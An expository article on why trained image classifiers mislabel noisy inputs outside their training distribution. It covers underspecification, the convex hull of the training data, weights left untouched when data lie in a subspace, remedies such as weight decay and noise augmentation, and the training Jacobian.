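# How trained classifiers behave on noisy inputs outside their training distribution

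## What training fixes and what it leaves open

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture, encoded as a list of numbers, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "ship". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable constants called weights. A training procedure sets the weights using pictures whose labels are already known. These pictures are a tiny fraction of all possible pictures, but the trained network assigns a label to every list of numbers of the right length, whether it encodes a clean photograph, a photograph with random specks or plain static. Noise, blur and poor lighting are common outside the laboratory, so a classifier's accuracy in use depends partly on labels that the training examples did not determine.

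### A classifier as a function

Write an input as a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers, one per pixel value. For a task with $K$ classes, the network computes a function $f$ that turns $x$ into $K$ raw scores $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, known as logits. The classifier's label for $x$ is the class with the highest logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

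The softmax outputs are positive numbers that add up to 1, and the largest is the network's confidence. Doubling every logit raises the confidence without changing the predicted label, so a confidence of 0.99 need not mean that 99 out of 100 such answers are right.

A decision region is the set of all inputs that receive the same label, and a decision boundary is the surface where two classes tie for the highest score. The regions fill the whole input space. An ordinary classifier has no region for "none of these", so it has to label static as a cat, a ship, or some other class on its list. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (Yousefzadeh, 2021) points out that even accuracy on ordinary new photographs depends partly on how the decision boundaries continue beyond the training examples.

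Most experiments on this subject use one of three collections of labelled pictures. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 values. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. Its ten classes include ships, frogs and trucks. ImageNet, in its usual form, holds more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers commonly resize each photograph to 150,528 values.

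### What the training loss constrains

Training starts from $n$ examples $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$, each a picture with its correct label, and adjusts the weights so as to reduce the average training loss

$$L(f) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big), \qquad \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) = -\log p_{y_i}(x_i).$$

The penalty $\ell$ is cross-entropy, a common choice. It is close to zero when the network gives the correct label a probability close to 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards 0.

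This formula depends on $f$ only through its values at $x_1, \dots, x_n$, so any function $g$ that agrees with $f$ at those $n$ inputs has $L(g) = L(f)$, whatever it does at other inputs. A network cannot realise every such $g$, because its output varies continuously with its input. The logits at a training image therefore put some limit on the logits at nearby inputs. How tight that limit is depends on how steeply the function changes around the image, and the loss contains no term for steepness.

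Test images normally come from the training distribution, the probability distribution that produced the training examples, so they estimate a classifier's average loss over that distribution but don't measure its behavior outside it. Two functions that differ only where the distribution has zero probability have the same average loss, so a test set of any size drawn from it cannot distinguish them. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors with similar average loss on the training distribution. They found such predictors in image recognition, medical imaging and language processing. The predictors behaved differently under changed conditions, even when their training runs differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes a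 run's random choices.

Training data can leave open how a classifier should label an extreme input. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The label is the sign of $x_1$, apart from occasional random flips, so the best rule uses only the sign of $x_1$. It labels the input $(1, 1000)$ as +1. A rule that reverses this answer whenever $x_2$ is larger than 10 in size would label the same input −1. Both rules would score equally well on any data set that could be collected, because a Gaussian value is that extreme less than once in $10^{22}$ draws. Van Amersfoort and colleagues remark that the sensible response depends on what $x_2$ measures, since a wildly abnormal medical reading deserves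 attention but the surface temperature of a distant planet does not. Choosing a response therefore requires knowledge from outside the training data.

In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) trained two identical networks to reproduce $\sin x$ for $x$ between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. One network received $x$ and the other received the pair $(\sin x, \cos x)$. Both had an error of 0.3% inside the training range. Between $\pi$ and $3\pi$, the first network's error was 155.9% and the second's was still 0.3%. The comparison is uneven because the designer supplied the periodic structure to the second network by including the answer among its inputs. The error inside the training range did not indicate whether a network had that structure.

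The same paper proves a limit that applies to any statistical procedure. Suppose that two candidate functions differ by $\varepsilon$ (in root mean square) over the training distribution, and that $n$ observations carry Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. A procedure that tries to tell from the data which candidate produced them will be right, for at least one of the two, with probability no greater than

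$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. If the candidates coincide over the training distribution, then $\varepsilon = 0$ and the bound is one half. More observations do not help, and the best available procedure is a coin toss. The theorem concerns functions with a numerical output, but the case $\varepsilon = 0$ carries over to classifiers, because two labelling rules that coincide on the training distribution generate identical data.

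*Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) trained classifiers to name the weekday of a date, using dates from 1900 to 2099. On dates from the other centuries between 1600 and 2399, the classifiers were right 6.7 to 15.4% of the time, while guessing among the seven weekdays would score 14.3%. The architecture could do the task, because a language model had written weights for it directly from a description of the calendar, and after one constant was corrected, those weights gave the right weekday for every date from 1600 to 2399. Some weights in the trained networks belonged to century digits that never occurred in training, so the data could not influence them. This cannot fully explain the failure, because networks that received the century as a single number, active in every example, did even worse, scoring 0.6 to 2.9%.

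### What selects among the functions that fit

A network usually has far more weights than training examples, and many settings of the weights bring the training loss to zero or close to it. Which of these a training run reaches depends on the architecture (how the network's units connect), the starting weights, the optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights) and any regularisation (an extra term in the loss that penalises some functions more than others).

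The basic optimiser is gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss most steeply. Vardi's survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that in linear regression, the weights end at the zero-loss solution closest to where they started. Different starting weights therefore give different functions that all fit the training data perfectly. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (2026) reports that a simplified non-linear network also ends at the zero-error solution nearest its starting weights.

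When a linear boundary can separate two classes, infinitely many boundaries usually can. From any starting weights, gradient descent on the logistic loss tends towards the boundary with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest training example. But it approaches that boundary extremely slowly, with the remaining discrepancy generally shrinking only like $1/\log T$ after $T$ steps. Real training runs stop long before the limit, so the starting weights can still matter. Vardi describes networks in which the size of the starting weights determines the solution if training halts at a fixed small loss. Regularisation changes the choice of solution more explicitly. A common form adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss, so that of two functions with equal training loss, the one with smaller weights has the lower total.

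The influence of architecture is easiest to see with almost no data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019), in *Identity Crisis*, trained networks to reproduce their input, using a single MNIST image as the only example. Every network fitted that image perfectly. On other images, shallow fully connected networks (in which each unit connects to all units of the next layer) returned something like white noise, while deeper ones returned the training image regardless of the input. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture, came close to reproducing any image when they had up to five layers, but with 20 layers they too returned the training image. For a network with a single linear layer, Zhang and colleagues derived the output exactly:

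$$f(x) = \Pi_{\parallel}(x) + R\,\Pi_{\perp}(x).$$

Here $\Pi_{\parallel}(x)$ is the part of the input that points along the training image, $\Pi_{\perp}(x)$ is the part at right angles to it, and $R$ is a random matrix that depends only on the starting weights. Training controls the first term and has no effect on the second.

Such behaviour also occurs with larger data sets. Zhang and colleagues repeated the exercise with 60,000 digits, and all three networks they compared then handled new digits well. But only the convolutional network still came close to reproducing its input when shown patterns unlike digits.

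Reproducing an image is a different task from labelling one, and the evidence from image classifiers is less direct. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, trained networks of five architectures with two optimisers and a range of step sizes and regularisation settings. Networks with nearly identical accuracy on training and test images differed markedly on data from outside the training distribution. The study tested how well the networks' internal features could separate classes absent from training, not how the original classifiers would label noisy images.

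### Training support and convex hull

The training support is the part of input space where the training distribution can produce examples. An out-of-distribution input is one that this distribution would rarely or never produce. The definition includes "rarely" because a Gaussian distribution can produce any value. In the two-feature example, the point $(1, 1000)$ is technically inside the support, but in practice it would almost never be drawn.

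Many authors use a different dividing line, the convex hull of the training examples. The hull contains every weighted average $\alpha_1 x_1 + \dots + \alpha_n x_n$ whose weights are non-negative and add up to 1. On the plane, it is the region enclosed by a rubber band stretched around the points. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines interpolation as prediction inside the hull and extrapolation as prediction outside it.

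By that definition, nearly all image classification is extrapolation. Yousefzadeh found that every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 lies outside the hull of the training images. With pixel values from 0 to 255, the farthest CIFAR-10 test image was about 3,500 units from the hull, while the average distance between two training images was 4,838.

This happens because a point lies outside the hull if it extends further than every training example in even one direction, and a space with thousands of dimensions has an enormous number of directions. Volume in such spaces also gathers near the surface, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) notes in explaining why even new draws from the same distribution tend to fall outside. In a ball of 784 dimensions, over 99.9% of the volume lies in the outermost 1% of the radius. For points spread uniformly through a ball,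 Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem showing that, as the dimension $d$ grows, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull if there are fewer than about $2^{d/2}/d$ examples. At $d = 100$, that is about 11 trillion examples.

An input can lie outside the convex hull of the training data and still be within the support of the training distribution, as ordinary test images are. An input can also lie inside the hull but outside the support. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (Šola, Shen and Bühlmann, 2026) studies problems where this happens, such as predicting the effect of drug combinations from data on single drugs. If the training data contain only doses of drug A alone and of drug B alone, then half a dose of each is an average of two training examples and lies within the hull, but the training distribution never produces it.

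Researchers disagree about whether the hull finding matters for neural networks. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, argued for examining the network's internal description of an image instead of its raw pixels. He compressed the 128 numbers in the last hidden layer of MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers and found that 8 numbers, sometimes 4, were enough to preserve the accuracy. In those few coordinates, most test images lay inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues had earlier found the opposite inside an ImageNet-trained network. Using 30 of its 512 internal values, they found 14% of MNIST test images inside the hull and hardly any from CIFAR or ImageNet. The two findings are compatible because Bonnasse-Gahot's compression is non-linear. It can straighten a curved arrangement of points, so that a point midway along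 an arc comes to lie between its ends. Whether an image lies inside the hull therefore depends on the choice of coordinates. Both papers conclude that hull membership is a poor guide to accuracy, and Bonnasse-Gahot found closeness to training examples a better one. For noisy inputs, the training support is a more useful notion than the hull.

### Why noise takes an image off the training support

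Random noise is a change to an input drawn without reference to the classifier, such as an independent Gaussian value added to each pixel value. A distortion is any change that degrades an input but leaves its true label intact, including noise, blur and low contrast. A worst-case, or adversarial, perturbation is a small change chosen to alter the classifier's label. Robustness to random noise can be measured by the noise error rate, which is the share of inputs misclassified at a stated noise strength. For worst-case perturbations, the corresponding measure is the boundary distance, the length of the shortest change that reaches a decision boundary.

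Photographs vary mostly along a small fraction of the possible directions in pixel space, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values and large patches of sky, fur or road vary together. Principal component analysis measures this by finding the direction in which a set of images varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variance, and so on. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) reports that 98 of these directions account for 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 pixel values, and that 86 do so for MNIST images, which have 784.

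Independent Gaussian noise has no such preference and spreads evenly over all directions. Let pixel values run from 0 to 1, and add noise with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.1$ to each. The expected squared length of the noise vector in any set of $m$ mutually perpendicular directions is $m\sigma^2$, so its typical length there is $\sigma\sqrt{m}$. For a CIFAR-10 image this gives

$$0.1\sqrt{3072} \approx 5.5 \text{ in total}, \quad 0.1\sqrt{98} \approx 1.0 \text{ within}, \quad 0.1\sqrt{2974} \approx 5.45 \text{ outside}$$

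the 98 leading directions. (Lengths at right angles combine by Pythagoras's theorem, so the parts do not add up to the total.) The total length hardly varies from one draw to the next, with a standard deviation of about 0.07. Only 3% of the squared length falls in the directions that hold 90% of the variance of real images. The table repeats the calculation for both collections, along with the component counts of Melamed and colleagues for 95% of the variance.

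| Images | Share of variance | Components | Noise length within them | Noise length outside them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 98 of 3,072 | 0.99 | 5.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 216 of 3,072 | 1.47 | 5.34 |
| MNIST | 90% | 86 of 784 | 0.93 | 2.64 |
| MNIST | 95% | 153 of 784 | 1.24 | 2.51 |

A distance of 5.5 is short compared with the distance between two typical photographs. Yousefzadeh's average of 4,838 between two CIFAR-10 training images becomes 19 on the 0-to-1 scale. The noise is unusual in its direction, and the same average allows a rough estimate of how unusual. The mean squared distance between two randomly chosen images is twice their total variance, so the total variance is near 180. Within the 98 leading directions, which hold 90% of that variance, a typical image differs from the average image by $\sqrt{0.9 \times 180} \approx 12.7$ units. The noise adds one unit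 there, a small change of a kind that the training images cover well. Beyond the first 216 components, where 5% of the variance remains, a typical image differs from the average by only $\sqrt{0.05 \times 180} \approx 3$ units, and the noise adds 5.3.

Real images vary a little in these outlying directions, and camera sensors produce some noise of their own, so the training support has no sharp edge. An image with faint noise may stay within the training distribution's range. Noise with standard deviation 0.1 takes the image outside that range by adding a combination of fine, uncorrelated variations that almost no training photograph contains. The logits for such an image depend heavily on how the architecture, starting weights, optimiser and regularisation happened to extend the learned function from the training images.

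## Training data confined to a subspace

In one simple setting, we can calculate exactly how a trained function extends beyond its data. Suppose all training inputs lie in a data subspace, a flat part of the input space with fewer dimensions than the whole, like a sheet of paper in a room. The inputs then do not vary in the orthogonal directions, those at right angles to the subspace. MNIST partly fits this description because some pixels at the edge of the frame are black in every training image.

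### Weights that training never changes

He, Tsai and Ward (2022), in *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space*, start with a linear model, which has one weight for each input value. Choose coordinates so that each input splits into a part $x_\parallel$ within the data subspace and a part $x_\perp$ orthogonal to it. The model and its squared-error loss are

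$$f(x) = w_\parallel \cdot x_\parallel + w_\perp \cdot x_\perp, \qquad J = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(f(x_i) - y_i\big)^2,$$

where $y_i$ is the target output for example $i$. The derivative of the loss with respect to the orthogonal weights is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_\perp} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(f(x_i) - y_i\big)\, x_{i,\perp} = 0,$$

because $x_{i,\perp} = 0$ for every training example. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its derivative, so $w_\perp$ keeps its random starting value however long training lasts. It has no effect on the output for any clean input in the subspace, so neither the training loss nor an ordinary test set reveals it. But adding noise $\varepsilon$ to an input changes the output by $w_\parallel \cdot \varepsilon_\parallel + w_\perp \cdot \varepsilon_\perp$, and the second term depends on the starting weights.

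Two training examples are enough to show the consequences. Let the inputs be $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, with labels +1 and −1, and let the sign of $f$ decide the label. Training brings the first weight to 1, which fits both examples perfectly. Suppose that one run began with a second weight of 0.2 and another with 2. Both end with zero training loss. Now add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.5 to both coordinates. For the input $(1, 0)$, the output becomes

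$$f = 1 + \varepsilon_1 + w_2\,\varepsilon_2,$$

which is Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation $0.5\sqrt{1 + w_2^2}$. The model errs when this is negative, and by symmetry the other input has the same error rate. With $\Phi$ again the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, the noise error rate is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{-1}{0.5\sqrt{1+w_2^2}}\right) = \begin{cases} \Phi(-1.96) \approx 2.5\% & \text{for } w_2 = 0.2,\\ \Phi(-0.89) \approx 18.6\% & \text{for } w_2 = 2.\end{cases}$$

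Setting $w_2$ to exactly zero would give 2.3%, all of it from noise along the data direction, which no choice of $w_2$ can remove.

The argument does not depend on the choice of coordinates, because rotating the data and the starting weights together rotates the whole training run. He et al. checked the argument on an MNIST classifier with 98.14% test accuracy. They altered the first-layer weights along the direction in which the images vary least. The output they tracked for an original image changed only when they also moved the image in that direction.

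### Two-layer ReLU networks

Melamed and colleagues extended the argument to a non-linear network with one hidden layer,

$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^m u_i \max(0,\, w_i \cdot x).$$

Each of the $m$ hidden units has a vector $w_i$ of input weights and a single output weight $u_i$. The ReLU function, $\max(0, z)$, keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. A unit is active for an input $x$ if $w_i \cdot x \geq 0$. The sign of $N(x)$ gives the label. Inputs have $d$ values, and the training data lie in a subspace $P$ of dimension $d - \ell$, leaving $\ell$ dimensions orthogonal to $P$. Each input weight is initialized from a Gaussian with variance $1/d$, a standard choice. The output weights are randomly set to $+1/\sqrt{m}$ or $-1/\sqrt{m}$ and stay fixed during training.

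For a training example $x$, the derivative of $N(x)$ with respect to $w_i$ is $u_i x$ if the unit is active and zero otherwise, so it always lies in $P$. Training therefore doesn't change $\hat w_i$, the part of $w_i$ orthogonal to $P$, just as in the linear model.

The first theorem concerns the gradient of the output with respect to the input, which measures how steeply the output changes as the input moves. Take any input $x_0$ in the subspace and let $k$ be the number of units active for it. Write $g_\perp$ for the part of the gradient at $x_0$ that is orthogonal to $P$. With probability at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$ over the starting weights, its length satisfies

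$$\|g_\perp\| \ge \sqrt{\tfrac12 \cdot \frac{k}{m} \cdot \frac{\ell}{d}}.$$

The proof starts from the fact that $g_\perp$ is the sum of $u_i \hat w_i$ over the active units. The $\hat w_i$ affect neither training nor the response to an input in $P$, so the set of units active for $x_0$ does not depend on them. The sum is therefore a random Gaussian vector with $\ell$ coordinates, each of variance $k/(md)$. Its squared length is close to $k\ell/(md)$ and very unlikely to be less than half of that.

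For MNIST images reduced to a 32-dimensional subspace, $d = 784$ and $\ell = 752$. If half the units are active, the typical length of the orthogonal gradient is 0.69, and the theorem guarantees at least 0.49 with near certainty. Random noise with standard deviation 0.1 per pixel has a length of about 2.7 in the orthogonal directions. If the gradient stays roughly constant over that distance, the noise typically changes the output by only about $0.1 \times 0.69 \approx 0.07$, while a worst-case perturbation of the same length, along the gradient, would change it by 1.9.

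A steep slope at one point does not guarantee that the label changes nearby, so the second theorem constructs a perturbation that changes it. For an input with label +1, the perturbation is

$$z = \alpha\Big(\sum_{i:\,u_i<0} \hat w_i \;-\; \sum_{i:\,u_i>0} \hat w_i\Big),$$

where the positive number $\alpha$ sets its length. For label −1 the sign reverses. Adding $z$ changes the input to unit $i$ by $\hat w_i \cdot z$. One part of this is $\alpha\|\hat w_i\|^2 \approx \alpha\ell/d$, positive for the units that lower the output and negative for those that raise it. The rest comes from the overlap of $\hat w_i$ with the other units' vectors. It is only about $\alpha\sqrt{\ell m}/d$ in size, because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. When $\ell$ is much larger than $m$, the first part dominates. The units that lower the output then receive more input and those that raise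 it receive less, until the sign of $N$ flips. The length needed is at most

$$\|z\| \;\le\; 8\sqrt{2}\;|N(x_0)|\;\frac{m}{k'}\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{\ell}},$$

where $k'$ is the number of active units whose output weight has the opposite sign to the label. The direction of $z$ is the same for every input apart from the reversal between labels.

If $\ell$ is a fixed fraction of $d$ and $k'$ a fixed fraction of $m$, the bound is a constant times $|N(x_0)|$. Melamed and colleagues trained with the logistic loss (two-class cross-entropy), whose gradient shrinks exponentially as the outputs grow, and they estimate that the smallest training outputs stop growing at around $\log^2 d$. An image with $d$ pixel values of ordinary size has a length of about $\sqrt d$, so the perturbation becomes small relative to the image as $d$ grows.

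The theorem requires $\ell \ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2 d)$, which allows at most three hidden units with the MNIST numbers above. Melamed and colleagues call the condition a technical limitation of their proof, and they found the same behaviour in experiments with much wider networks.

### Longer training

*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) objects that this fragility comes from stopping training early with large starting weights. Under the logistic loss, the weights within the data subspace grow without limit with continued training while the orthogonal ones stay fixed, so the orthogonal weights' share of the total falls towards zero.

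The two-point example shows how slow this is. With the logistic loss, the first weight grows at the rate $1/(1+e^{w_1})$. Starting from zero, it reaches 1 after about 2.7 units of training time (the number of steps multiplied by the step size). The run with a second weight of 2 matches the other run's 2.5% error rate only when its first weight reaches 10, which takes about 22,000 units, or 220,000 steps of size 0.1. The objection does not apply under squared error, because the first weight stops at 1 and the second weight keeps its influence permanently.

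Haldar and colleagues propose a different cause of fragility that would persist however long the network trained. In their model, the data form several clusters, each shifted off the shared subspace by a small random offset, so the orthogonal gradient is no longer zero. The network learns weights that respond to these offsets, which act as extra constant terms for telling the clusters apart. They prove, for two-layer ReLU networks with both layers trained, that the perturbation needed to change a label shrinks as the number of orthogonal dimensions grows. This holds whatever the starting weights, so smaller ones would not remove this kind of fragility.

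### Smaller starting weights and weight decay

When the starting weights are the cause, the most direct remedy is to make them smaller. Melamed and colleagues show that if each input weight starts with standard deviation $\beta$, the orthogonal gradient is very unlikely to exceed $\beta\sqrt{2k\ell/m}$. Reducing $\beta$ from the standard $1/\sqrt d$ to $1/(d\sqrt 2)$ lowers this bound to $1/\sqrt d$. Reversing an output of ordinary size would then take a perturbation about as long as the image itself.

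One experiment used MNIST images projected onto 32 principal components and divided the starting weights in the first layer of a three-layer network by various factors. For 200 random points, the length of the perturbation orthogonal to the data subspace needed to change the label grew as the starting weights shrank. The length needed within the subspace stayed almost the same.

Small starting weights slow training, especially in deep networks. A study by He and colleagues examined linear networks with $L$ layers, whose weight matrices multiply together into a single weight vector. If that vector starts with a small length $\epsilon$, the time it takes to change appreciably is at least proportional to $\epsilon^{2/L - 1}$. Halving the weights in all layers of a ten-layer network divides $\epsilon$ by $2^{10}$, which raises this minimum time by a factor of $2^8 = 256$. Larger starting weights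 do not always prevent the delay. In one simulation with ten layers, the weights started well away from zero but drifted close to it and stayed there for about 60,000 iterations.

Weight decay, the squared-weight penalty mentioned earlier, instead shrinks the orthogonal weights during training. Let the penalty be $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda$ times the sum of squares, so that $\lambda$ sets its strength. The data contribute nothing to the gradient of $\hat w_i$, so the penalty alone determines each step. With step size $\eta$,

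$$\hat w_i^{(t+1)} = \hat w_i^{(t)} - \eta\lambda\,\hat w_i^{(t)} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\hat w_i^{(t)}, \qquad \hat w_i^{(T)} = (1-\eta\lambda)^T\,\hat w_i^{(0)}.$$

With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, each step multiplies the orthogonal weights by 0.999, so the second weight in the two-point example falls from 2 to 0.2 in about 2,300 steps. The penalty also acts on the weights that fit the data, so under squared error the first weight settles at $1/(1+\lambda) \approx 0.99$ instead of 1. That small shift is harmless here, but in small regression experiments He and colleagues found that stronger weight decay reduced the network's response to orthogonal changes but raised both training and test loss.

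*Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Laus, Parkinson and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar benefit for linear networks of any depth with all layers trained. The networks learn to reconstruct a signal from fewer measurements than it has dimensions, when all the signals lie in an unknown subspace. During training, the fitting error first drops quickly to a level set by $\lambda$. The orthogonal weights then shrink over a much longer period, roughly proportional to $1/(\eta\lambda)$, so a run that stops as soon as the training loss levels off misses most of the benefit.

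They also compare the reconstruction errors when the measurements contain Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. For signals of 200 values, 100 measurements and a subspace of dimension 5, the noise terms in their bounds are about $2.2\sigma$ with weight decay and $11.5\sigma$ without it, before constants that the theorem does not specify. Weight decay again worsens the fit. In their tests of different weight decay strengths $\lambda$, the relative fitting error was roughly $10\lambda$.

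### Adding noise to the training data

A third remedy is to make the training inputs vary in the orthogonal directions, so that the loss depends on the weights there. Take the linear model with a single orthogonal coordinate, and set that coordinate to $\sigma\xi_i$ in example $i$, where $\xi_i$ is a standard Gaussian value unrelated to the label. Averaged over the noise, the loss for one example is

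$$\tfrac12\big(w_\parallel \cdot x_{i,\parallel} - y_i\big)^2 + \tfrac12\,\sigma^2 w_\perp^2.$$

The noise acts on average as weight decay of strength $\lambda = \sigma^2$, applied only to the orthogonal weight.

A real training set contains a finite number of noise values, and these correlate slightly with the labels by chance. Let $r_i$ be the error that remains on example $i$ after the best fit using $x_\parallel$ alone, and let $\rho$ be the typical size of these errors. To a good approximation, the orthogonal weight that minimises the loss is

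$$w_\perp \approx \frac{1}{\sigma}\cdot\frac{\frac1n\sum_i r_i\,\xi_i}{\frac1n\sum_i \xi_i^2}.$$

The denominator is close to 1. The numerator averages $n$ independent terms with mean zero, so its typical size is $\rho/\sqrt n$. The weight therefore has a typical size of $\rho/(\sigma\sqrt n)$, and keeping it below a tolerance $\tau$ requires

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\rho^2}{\tau^2\sigma^2}.$$

The number of examples must grow in inverse proportion to the noise variance, because weaker noise lets gradient descent fit a chance correlation with a larger weight. With $\rho = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, 2,500 examples reduce the weight to about 0.1, while $\sigma = 0.01$ would require 250,000. With $\sigma = 0.01$ and only 100 examples, the best-fitting weight is around 5, worse than either starting value in the two-run example. He et al. prove a bound of the same form, a constant divided by $\sigma\sqrt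 n$, for linear networks of any depth.

Weak noise also slows training. Near the solution, each step multiplies the remaining error in $w_\perp$ by about $1 - \eta\sigma^2$, so convergence time is proportional to $1/\sigma^2$. When the noise is so weak that the best-fitting weight is large, slow convergence can help, because stopping early keeps the weight from growing that large.

In experiments by He and colleagues, ReLU networks needed far more data than linear networks. The squared change in their output under orthogonal noise fell roughly as $1/(\sigma^2 n^b)$, with $b$ between 0.33 and 0.46 depending mainly on depth, compared with $b = 1$ for linear networks. If $b = 0.4$, halving the standard deviation of the training noise requires 32 times as many examples to keep the same stability, compared with four times as many for a linear network.

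This remedy also reduces accuracy. Someone who does not know the data subspace has to add noise in every direction, including those that carry information about the label. An example shifted along the subspace keeps its original target, which is wrong at the new position by an amount proportional to $\sigma$ when the target varies smoothly. This adds a term proportional to $\sigma^2$ to the squared error.

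When the data lie on a curved surface, even noise at right angles to the surface can produce contradictory labels. Suppose the inputs lie on a circle of radius 1, with label +1 on the right half and −1 on the left. Noise that moves an example inward by more than 1 carries it past the centre, where the nearest part of the circle has the other label. With Gaussian noise along the radius, this happens to about 0.003% of examples at standard deviation 0.25, 2.3% at 0.5 and 16% at 1. The network then has to fit both labels in the same place, and its best output there under squared error is an average of the two. He and colleagues give no formula for how much accuracy this loses on a general curved surface. They consider only noise smaller than the distance at which a point can have more than one nearest point on the surface, which is 1 for this circle.

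### Data that are only roughly flat

Real photographs vary a little even outside the main subspace, so most orthogonal weights change slowly during training instead of staying fixed. In the linear model, weights along a direction change at a rate proportional to the data's variance in it. By the estimate of total variance used earlier, the first 98 principal components of CIFAR-10 have an average variance of about 1.7, while those beyond the first 216 average about 0.003. Weights on these minor components would change about 500 times more slowly, and how much of their starting values remains depends on how long training lasts.

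Slow learning can also leave a useful weight too small. *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a classifier that separates birds from insects. Wing length varies widely and separates most cases, but the smallest birds overlap with the largest insects, and only a beak, a feature with little variance, distinguishes them. Gradient descent learns to use wing length quickly and the beak slowly. A network can label every training example correctly long before its decision boundary is a safe distance from them. In the paper's experiments, much longer training greatly improved resistance to worst-case perturbations. So did second-order optimisers, which correct for the different learning speeds, although batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales a network's internal values, reduced the gains.

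Curvature limits the theory further. Haldar, Xing and Song estimated the local dimension of the image collections, meaning the number of directions in which an image can change while still resembling its near neighbours. Three methods gave between 13 and 38 for MNIST and between 9 and 32 for CIFAR-10, well below the number of principal components needed for 90% of the variance. If the images lie on a curved surface, a direction can be at right angles to the surface near one image and run along it near another. Training on the second image then changes the weights in that direction, so the argument about unchanged weights does not apply. Melamed and colleagues leave curved surfaces as an open problem.

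Their theorems also assume that only the first layer is trained. He and colleagues show that the unchanged weights persist in ReLU networks of any depth when all layers are trained, provided that the first layer is fully connected and there is no weight decay. But training the later layers can strengthen or weaken the signal from those weights. In deep linear networks, He and colleagues found that the overall response to orthogonal changes tends to grow during training if the weights start small and to shrink if they start large. For deep ReLU networks they prove only an upper limit on the response, so the evidence that trained networks are fragile is experimental. Melamed and colleagues trained all layers of a five-layer network on seven points along a line in the plane, and the decision boundary passed close to the points in the orthogonal direction. Dividing the starting weights by 3,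 or adding weight decay, made the boundary almost perpendicular to the line.

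## Networks that differ only in their random seed

In a linear model trained on flat data, the orthogonal weights keep the values the random seed gave them. Real images are only roughly flat and most classifiers are non-linear, so inspecting the data is not enough to identify such weights. Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent Through the Training Jacobian*, found the corresponding directions by differentiating through an entire training run to see how each final weight depended on each starting weight.

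### The training Jacobian

Hold the training examples, their order and the number of steps fixed. Training is then a function $F$ that turns a vector of $N$ starting weights, $\theta_0$, into a vector of $N$ final weights. The training Jacobian is the $N \times N$ matrix of its derivatives:

$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial F_i(\theta_0)}{\partial \theta_{0,j}}, \qquad F(\theta_0 + \delta) \approx F(\theta_0) + J\delta \quad \text{for a small change } \delta.$$

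A singular value decomposition writes this matrix as

$$J = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top},$$

where the $v_i$ are mutually perpendicular directions of length 1, and so are the $u_i$. If the starting weights change by a length $\epsilon$ along $v_i$, the final weights change by $\sigma_i \epsilon$ along $u_i$. Training partly erases the change if the singular value $\sigma_i$ is below 1 and magnifies it if $\sigma_i$ is above 1. If $\sigma_i = 1$ and $u_i = v_i$, the change survives training unaltered.

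A singular value of 1 can arise, for example, with the quadratic loss $\tfrac12 \sum_i h_i \theta_i^2$. Gradient descent with very small steps gives $\theta_i(t) = e^{-h_i t}\,\theta_i(0)$ after training time $t$, so the singular value is $e^{-h_i t}$. With curvature $h_i = 1$ and $t = 10$, it is about 0.00005, so almost nothing of the starting value remains. If $h_i = 0$, the loss is flat in that direction and the singular value is 1. The orthogonal weights of the linear model lie in such flat directions.

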